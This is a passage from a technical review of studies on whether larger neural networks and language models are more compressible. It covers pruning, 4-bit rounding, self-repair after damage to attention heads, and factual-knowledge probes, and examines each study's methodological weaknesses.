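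Both results are useful to engineers, but to measure the share s(N), the compressed network has to match the uncompressed network it came from. Matching a smaller network is not enough, because the large network would then have lost whatever made it better.

Maddox and colleagues found that trained image classifiers have a lower effective dimension as they get wider. Effective dimension is their count of the directions in which the weights matter. A later study of language models reported that larger models are more compressible and have tighter guaranteed upper limits on their error on new text.

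Both findings have weaknesses. Maddox and colleagues studied networks with roughly 100,000 to 1.6 million parameters on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, and calculated effective dimension from about 100 of the largest eigenvalues. Each eigenvalue adds at most 1, so the method cannot give a figure above about 100 for any network. This is a fair approximation only if the other directions are negligible, and 100 directions seem too few to tell 100 kinds of object apart. In the study of language models, the compressed models were trained in a restricted way and predicted text far worse than ordinary models, so their compressibility is weak evidence about the models people use.

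A more general objection is that networks reported as easy to prune were often trained too little to use their full capacity, or were judged by a loose standard for "no loss" in performance. When a well-trained language model finds a compact way to do one thing, training can always lower its loss further by using the other weights to learn something else. On this view, the share of weights that can be removed should rise with model size only when a network has nothing left to learn.

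### When the task runs out

Matveev, Esser and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, tested this in a setting where they controlled how much there was to learn. They measured how many directions a trained network needs, in four steps:

1. Record the trained network's outputs on a set of inputs.
2. Find the directions in which small changes to the weights alter those outputs most, and rank them.
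3. Set all weights back to a reference point, such as zero, and restore their trained values only along the k highest-ranked directions.
4. Find the smallest k at which the network performs within a chosen tolerance.

They call this k the behavioral recovery rank. The task was to imitate a "teacher", a random network with 10 inputs, 10 hidden units and 10 outputs. The "students" had the same design but between 3 and 20 hidden units, and each extra unit added 21 parameters.

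Up to the teacher's width of 10 units, each additional unit raised the recovery rank by 10.8, so about half of the new parameters added a direction that mattered. Beyond that width, each unit added only 1.7 directions, or 8% of its parameters. When Matveev and colleagues estimated from the data where the trend changes, they got 9.5 units, close to the teacher's width.

Pruning did not reveal this change. Matveev and colleagues pruned the same students by removing the smallest weights, the weights with the lowest saliency, or whole hidden units. With all three methods, the number of parameters that had to be kept continued to grow as the students became wider than the teacher. From pruning alone, the wide students would seem to be using their extra parameters.

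This is probably because the redundancy lies in combinations of weights spread over many units, while pruning can delete only individual weights or units. When Matveev and colleagues recalculated the output layer after each deletion, the count for removing whole units stopped growing, but the other two counts still rose. A constant share after simple pruning is therefore weak evidence that the true share is constant. The recovery rank does not give a usable compression method, because storing a single direction takes as many numbers as storing the whole network.

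The results also depend on the tolerance. When the restored network had to match the original very closely, the recovery rank kept growing beyond the teacher's width because many weak directions began to affect the match.

Matveev and colleagues then trained networks with 26,506 to 152,970 parameters on MNIST's handwritten digits. The recovery rank grew roughly in proportion to the parameter count. They take this as a sign that capacity limits these networks, so the networks make use of extra width.

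That reading is doubtful. The smallest network labeled 95.3% of test digits correctly and the largest 96.9%, while the strictest threshold was only 92%, which a network without hidden units nearly reaches. The wider networks needed more directions to reach an accuracy that the narrowest could already reach, so they may have spread the same solution over more weights. Matveev and colleagues also restored the digit networks from their random starting values instead of from zero, a choice that weakened the leveling-off in the teacher experiment, and they trained only one network of each width.

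The digit networks add to the doubts about counting 100 eigenvalues. Even 12,000 directions did not quite restore their full accuracy, though their task is much easier than CIFAR-100.

### The same rounding on fourteen language models

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression*, applied the same compression to 14 public language models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters. They measured the rise in loss, in nats per token, on 64 mathematics problems, 64 programming tasks and 64 questions that require combining facts from several passages. A rise of one nat means that the probability the model gives the correct token falls, on average, by a factor of 2.7.

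The table gives results for mathematics. Its last column shows the density at which pruning the smallest weights first raised the loss by at least one nat.

| Model | Loss increase, 4-bit rounding | Loss increase, 30% pruned | Density at one nat of damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 0.56 | 0.49 | 60% |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 0.40 | 0.24 | 60% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 0.13 | 0.00 | 50% |
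| Qwen3, 8 billion | 0.28 | 0.03 | 50% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 0.09 | 0.06 | 40% |
| Gemma 3, 270 million | 1.99 | 3.49 | 70% |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 0.95 | 1.31 | 70% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 0.72 | 0.83 | 60% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 0.40 | 0.68 | 60% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 0.33 | 4.04 | 70% |
| OLMo 3, 7 billion | 0.16 | 0.03 | 35% |
| OLMo 3, 32 billion | 0.04 | 0.01 | 20% |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion | 0.94 | 0.68 | 60% |
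| Muse, 30 billion | 1.58 | 0.17 | 55% |

Within each family, 4-bit rounding generally hurts larger models less. The smallest Gemma 3 model loses two nats, and the largest loses a third of a nat. Cheng and colleagues put the loss at one to two nats for small models and a few tenths for large ones. Two exceptions are the smallest Qwen3 model, which loses only about half a nat, and Muse, which has 30 billion parameters but loses more than any other model except the smallest Gemma.

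At 3 bits, larger models no longer have an advantage. The loss rises by 6 to 28 nats in 12 of the 14 models. Guessing at random among 250,000 possible tokens would give a loss of only 12.4 nats, so many of these models give high probability to wrong tokens, and the exact size of the increase means little. Only the two OLMo models do better, and the larger one's loss rises by 0.4 to 1.2 nats.

Most of these models therefore need about 4 bits per weight across a hundredfold range of sizes, so there is no sign that the total number of bits grows sublinearly with model size. However, the rounding method may hide a trend. It uses one scale for each row of a weight matrix, and rows are usually longer in larger models, so a single very large weight makes rounding less accurate for more of the other weights.

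The pruning results allow a rough estimate of the exponent g in s(N) = k × N^(−g), if the share of weights that has to remain, s, is taken to be the density at one nat of damage. For Qwen3, that density falls from 60% to 40% as N grows 23-fold, so g is 0.13. For OLMo 3, it falls from 35% to 20% as N grows less than fivefold, so g is 0.37. For Gemma 3, it starts and ends at 70%, so g is zero. If these shares tracked information, capacity would grow as N^0.87 for Qwen3, N^0.63 for OLMo 3 and N for Gemma 3.

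None of the three estimates is reliable. A model that has lost a nat per token is far from equivalent to the original, and Cheng and colleagues tested only a limited set of densities. If the largest Qwen3 model had reached that loss at 50% density instead of 40%, g for the Qwen3 family would be 0.06.

The pruning method matters as much as the size. Wanda, which also takes the size of a weight's inputs into account, moved the one-nat point from 50% to 30% for the Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, and from 60% to 40% for the Gemma 3 model of the same size. Each shift is as large as the whole difference between the smallest and largest Qwen3 models. (Wanda left the word tables alone, so its densities cover slightly fewer weights.)

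Differences between families are larger still. In the four models with about 30 billion parameters, deleting 30% of the weights raises the mathematics loss by 0.01 to 4.04 nats, depending on the model. Cheng and colleagues did not determine which features of the training cause these differences.

Compression sometimes lowered the loss on the questions that combine facts, by up to 0.8 nats at 4 bits. A lower loss does not necessarily mean better answers, since the share of exactly correct answers did not rise in the four cases Cheng and colleagues checked, all pruned versions of the largest OLMo model.

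### Larger models repair less

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) reported what looks like the opposite result in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*. They studied how well six Pythia models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, compensate for damage to one small mechanism.

The task is to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". Certain attention heads, called retrieval heads, find the name and raise its score. Gupta and colleagues measured how much higher the right name scored than the wrong one, in logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. In undamaged models, the difference was about 4 to 5 logits. At 4.3 logits, a model gives the right name about 74 times the probability of the wrong one.

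They then switched off retrieval heads until each model had lost about 0.8 logits of direct support for the right name. If nothing else in the network changed, the gap between the two names' logits would shrink by the same amount. The table compares this loss with the actual change in the output. The last column is calculated from the 300 billion tokens on which every Pythia model was trained.

| Parameters | Damage (logits) | Harm at the output | Share of damage reaching the output | Training tokens per parameter |
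|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 | none | 730 |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.23 | none | 300 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.76 | −0.03 | none | 210 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 | 54% | 110 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.83 | 0.56 | 68% | 43 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 68% | 25 |

The three smaller models repaired all of the damage and ended up slightly better than before, while more than half of it remained in the three larger ones.

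Part of the repair comes from suppression heads, which normally lower the score of a name the model is about to predict. When the retrieval heads add less to that score, the suppression heads lower it less, so the score recovers. In the smallest model, suppression normally removes about 1.1 logits, or a quarter of the difference between the names' scores. In the largest it removes 0.2, so reducing it can restore little. The remaining heads also compensate less as models get larger, offsetting about 80% of the remaining shortfall in the smallest model and 9% in the largest.

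The larger models still have backup heads. When Gupta and colleagues prevented 34 of them from adjusting in the 12-billion-parameter model, the harm rose by another 0.3 logits. In the intact model, other components may partly cancel the backup heads' help, though they have not tested this.

Rounding the retrieval heads to 4 bits instead of switching them off produced a similar pattern. The share of the damage that reached the output rose from 55% in the smallest Pythia model to 91% in the largest, and from 41% in the 125-million-parameter OPT model to 98% in the 6.7-billion-parameter one. Pruning a random half of the attention heads gave no steady trend with size. A steady trend appeared only when the pruning removed many of the most important retrieval heads.

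### How both results can hold

The final harm is the initial damage multiplied by the share that the network fails to repair. Cheng and colleagues measured only the final harm. Gupta and colleagues made the initial damage roughly equal in every model and measured the share that remained, so their experiment does not show how much damage the same compression would do to models of different sizes.

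Based on the Pythia figures for 4-bit rounding, the 12-billion-parameter model would suffer less final harm than the 410-million-parameter model if rounding did less than 60% as much initial damage to it (0.55 / 0.91). This is plausible because rounding errors partly cancel when a unit adds up many inputs, and larger models have wider layers. Gupta and colleagues rounded 170 retrieval heads to 4 bits in the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, and the damage still fell short of their 0.5-logit target.

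The two studies also test different abilities. One circuit that retrieves names from fixed sentence patterns may behave differently from the many mechanisms behind mathematics or programming. Gupta and colleagues compressed only attention heads and always left the suppression heads intact, whereas rounding a whole model would also damage the parts that repair errors.

Neither result measures how much information the weights hold. Repair shows that a network can do the same job in more than one way, which is a form of redundancy, and the larger models had less of it in this task. But a suppression head that happens to offset damage may hold as many bits as any other head. Accuracy would also not reveal the harm to the larger models, because a model that favored the right name by 4.3 logits still gives it about 40 times the probability of the wrong one after that margin falls by 0.58.

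### Size or training data per parameter

When every model in a family trains on the same text, the largest gets the least training per parameter. The last column of the Pythia table shows that the 12-billion-parameter model trained on 25 tokens per parameter and the 410-million-parameter model on 730. Any difference in compressibility between them could come from size or from how much of their capacity the weights use. Most comparisons across sizes have this problem.

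The formula for rounding damage in *Scaling Laws for Precision* predicts that, with training data held constant, the damage falls to about a third between the smallest and largest of these models. If the data had grown in proportion to the parameters, the predicted damage would have risen by about 80%. Larger models could therefore appear either more or less compressible, depending on how long they were trained.

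*Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs*, by Ouyang and colleagues and first released in 2024, reports that undertrained models tolerate low-bit quantization better. This may be because an undertrained model has not yet learned much that rounding could destroy. That would not mean its weights can hold less information.

Cheng and colleagues tried to separate the effect of model size from that of training length by using Pythia checkpoints. They combined three sizes, from 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters, with three training lengths of 34, 134 and 300 billion tokens. They then fitted formulas that predicted compression damage from size, training length and starting loss. The formulas worked for mathematics and programming within that range of sizes. For a model with 6.9 billion parameters, their average errors were 0.19 to 0.96 nats, while a rule that ignored both size and training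 length was off by only 0.05 to 0.15 nats. These measurements therefore did not establish a stable relation between size and compressibility, though one may exist.

Newer models often train on far more text per parameter, so they should be harder to compress. Llama 3 8B, for example, collapsed when GPTQ rounded its weights to 2 bits, whereas the older OPT-175B did not. But newer models are not harder to compress by every method. Gemma 4 31B lost almost three times as much on mathematics from 4-bit rounding as the older Gemma 3 27B, yet when Cheng and colleagues deleted 30% of the weights, the older model lost six times as much as the newer one.

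A fair test would train several sizes of one design on the same number of tokens per parameter, enough to use each model's full capacity, and then find the smallest compressed version of each that performs equally well. *QuEST* comes closest. It found that a compressed parameter could replace the same fraction of an uncompressed one at every model size, but its experiments covered only models of up to 800 million parameters.

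### How many facts released models know

A more direct way than compression to measure how much larger models store is to ask released models about facts they can only know by having memorized them. For example, the date a small museum opened cannot be worked out by reasoning, so a model that knows it must store it in its weights. Li (2026) used this method in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* on models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters.

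The test has 1,400 questions, 200 in each of seven tiers of difficulty. Many ask when an institution or place was founded. Others name a computer scientist and ask for the person's field and one paper, system or colleague. Six models of increasing size define the tiers. A question belongs to tier 3, for example, if the third model answers it and the second does not. Tier 7 holds the questions none of the six can answer. A model's score is the average of its seven tier scores.

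Across 93 models with known sizes, a tenfold increase in parameters raised the score by 15.9 percentage points, and this relationship explained 91% of the variation in scores. For mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters explained 67% of the variation, while the number active for each token explained 41%. This agrees with Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that rarely used parameters store almost as much as the rest.

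A score that rises by the same amount for every tenfold increase in N is logarithmic in N, but the number of facts a model knows may still grow linearly. Li argues that larger models know rarer facts and that, because the frequencies of facts follow a power law, the number a model knows grows only logarithmically. This would conflict with the linear limit of about two bits per parameter that Li also relies on. If storage is linear, a model with ten times as many parameters knows ten times as many facts.

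The logarithm more likely comes from the choice of questions. Suppose every model stores one fact for every 100 parameters and learns the most common facts first. The table gives the models' scores on two tests that cover the same 10 billion facts. In the first test, the questions are spread evenly over all the facts. In the second, a quarter of the questions come from each of four groups: the 10 million most common facts, the rest of the top 100 million, the rest of the top billion, and the remainder.

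| Parameters | Facts stored | Score, questions drawn evenly | Score, questions spread over levels of rarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 10 million | 0.1% | 25% |
| 10 billion | 100 million | 1% | 50% |
| 100 billion | 1 billion | 10% | 75% |
| 1 trillion | 10 billion | 100% | 100% |

The same linear storage gives a linear score on one test and a logarithmic score on the other. Li's test gives a logarithmic score because its tiers come from models whose sizes rise by factors of 4 to 15, and each tier counts equally. The smallest model has 0.5 billion parameters and the fifth has a trillion, which is 3.3 factors of ten more. By construction, the fifth answers four more tiers than the smallest, or 57 percentage points. The test's design alone therefore produces a gain of about 17 points per factor of ten, close to the measured 15.9.

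The straight line is also compatible with sublinear storage. If the number of stored facts grew as the square root of N, the last column of the table would be 25%, 31%, 50% and 56%. The score would still rise by 25 points for every hundredfold increase in size, half as much as in the table, and a different spread of questions could restore the original slope. Finding the exponent requires knowing how often each fact appears in the training text, which Li could only approximate. For 78 questions about places and institutions, Wikipedia page views correlated at 0.77 with the share of models that answered correctly. For the computer scientists, citation counts and a related index together explained only about 35% of the variation.

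Other tests of factual knowledge produce a curve of the same shape. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) reports that recall rises with the logarithm of the parameter count across 16 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. Llama models fall above the common trend, and Gemma and Qwen models fall below it. *Beyond Questions* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.81, across ten models, between the logarithm of size and a combined measure of the amount and accuracy of models' knowledge. These studies have the same limitation, because a test with both common and rare facts tends to produce such a curve under many different rates of storage.

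### Recall is not storage

A model may also hold facts that it fails to produce. *Empty shelves or lost keys?* (Calderon and Yona, 2026) reports that the most capable models have encoded nearly all of the facts in question but have trouble recalling many of them. In Li's results, letting DeepSeek V4 Pro reason before answering raised its score by 17.3 points with no change to its weights. By Li's line, a gain that large would be expected from a twelvefold increase in parameters. Across 30 such comparisons of a model with and without reasoning, the average gain was only 2.3 points. Reasoning lowered some scores, partly because the models declined to answer more often.

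Larger models could therefore score higher partly because they recall a greater share of what they store, in which case the number of correct answers would grow faster than the amount stored.

Scoring rules also change the slope. Li's original version subtracted a point for each wrong answer but did not let the score for any tier fall below zero, although the paper said tier scores could be negative. *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* reports a rerun of the code without this floor. Small models, which guess more, scored lower, and the slope nearly doubled, from about 15 to 28 points for every tenfold increase in size. The fit became looser, explaining 82% of the variation instead of 92%. The paper also flags 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong.

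With both corrections, the estimated size of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fell from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. The replicators do not trust the lower figure either. Li agreed that the method cannot yet reliably estimate the sizes of unreleased models, and the revised version no longer penalizes wrong answers. Because changing the scoring rule can double the slope, the slope cannot be a direct measure of how storage grows.

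In every version of the analysis, newer models stored no more rare facts than older ones with the same number of parameters. Across 100 models released between September 2023 and June 2026, Li found a gain of 0.13 points per month, statistically indistinguishable from zero. If knowledge per parameter had doubled every three and a half months, as some researchers estimate for general ability, the gain would have been about 1.3 points. The result held in the replication after allowing for differences between companies and model families. Over the same years, scores on GPQA Diamond's science questions rose by about two points per month at a fixed size. A small recent model can therefore match a much larger old one on reasoning questions and still store far fewer facts.
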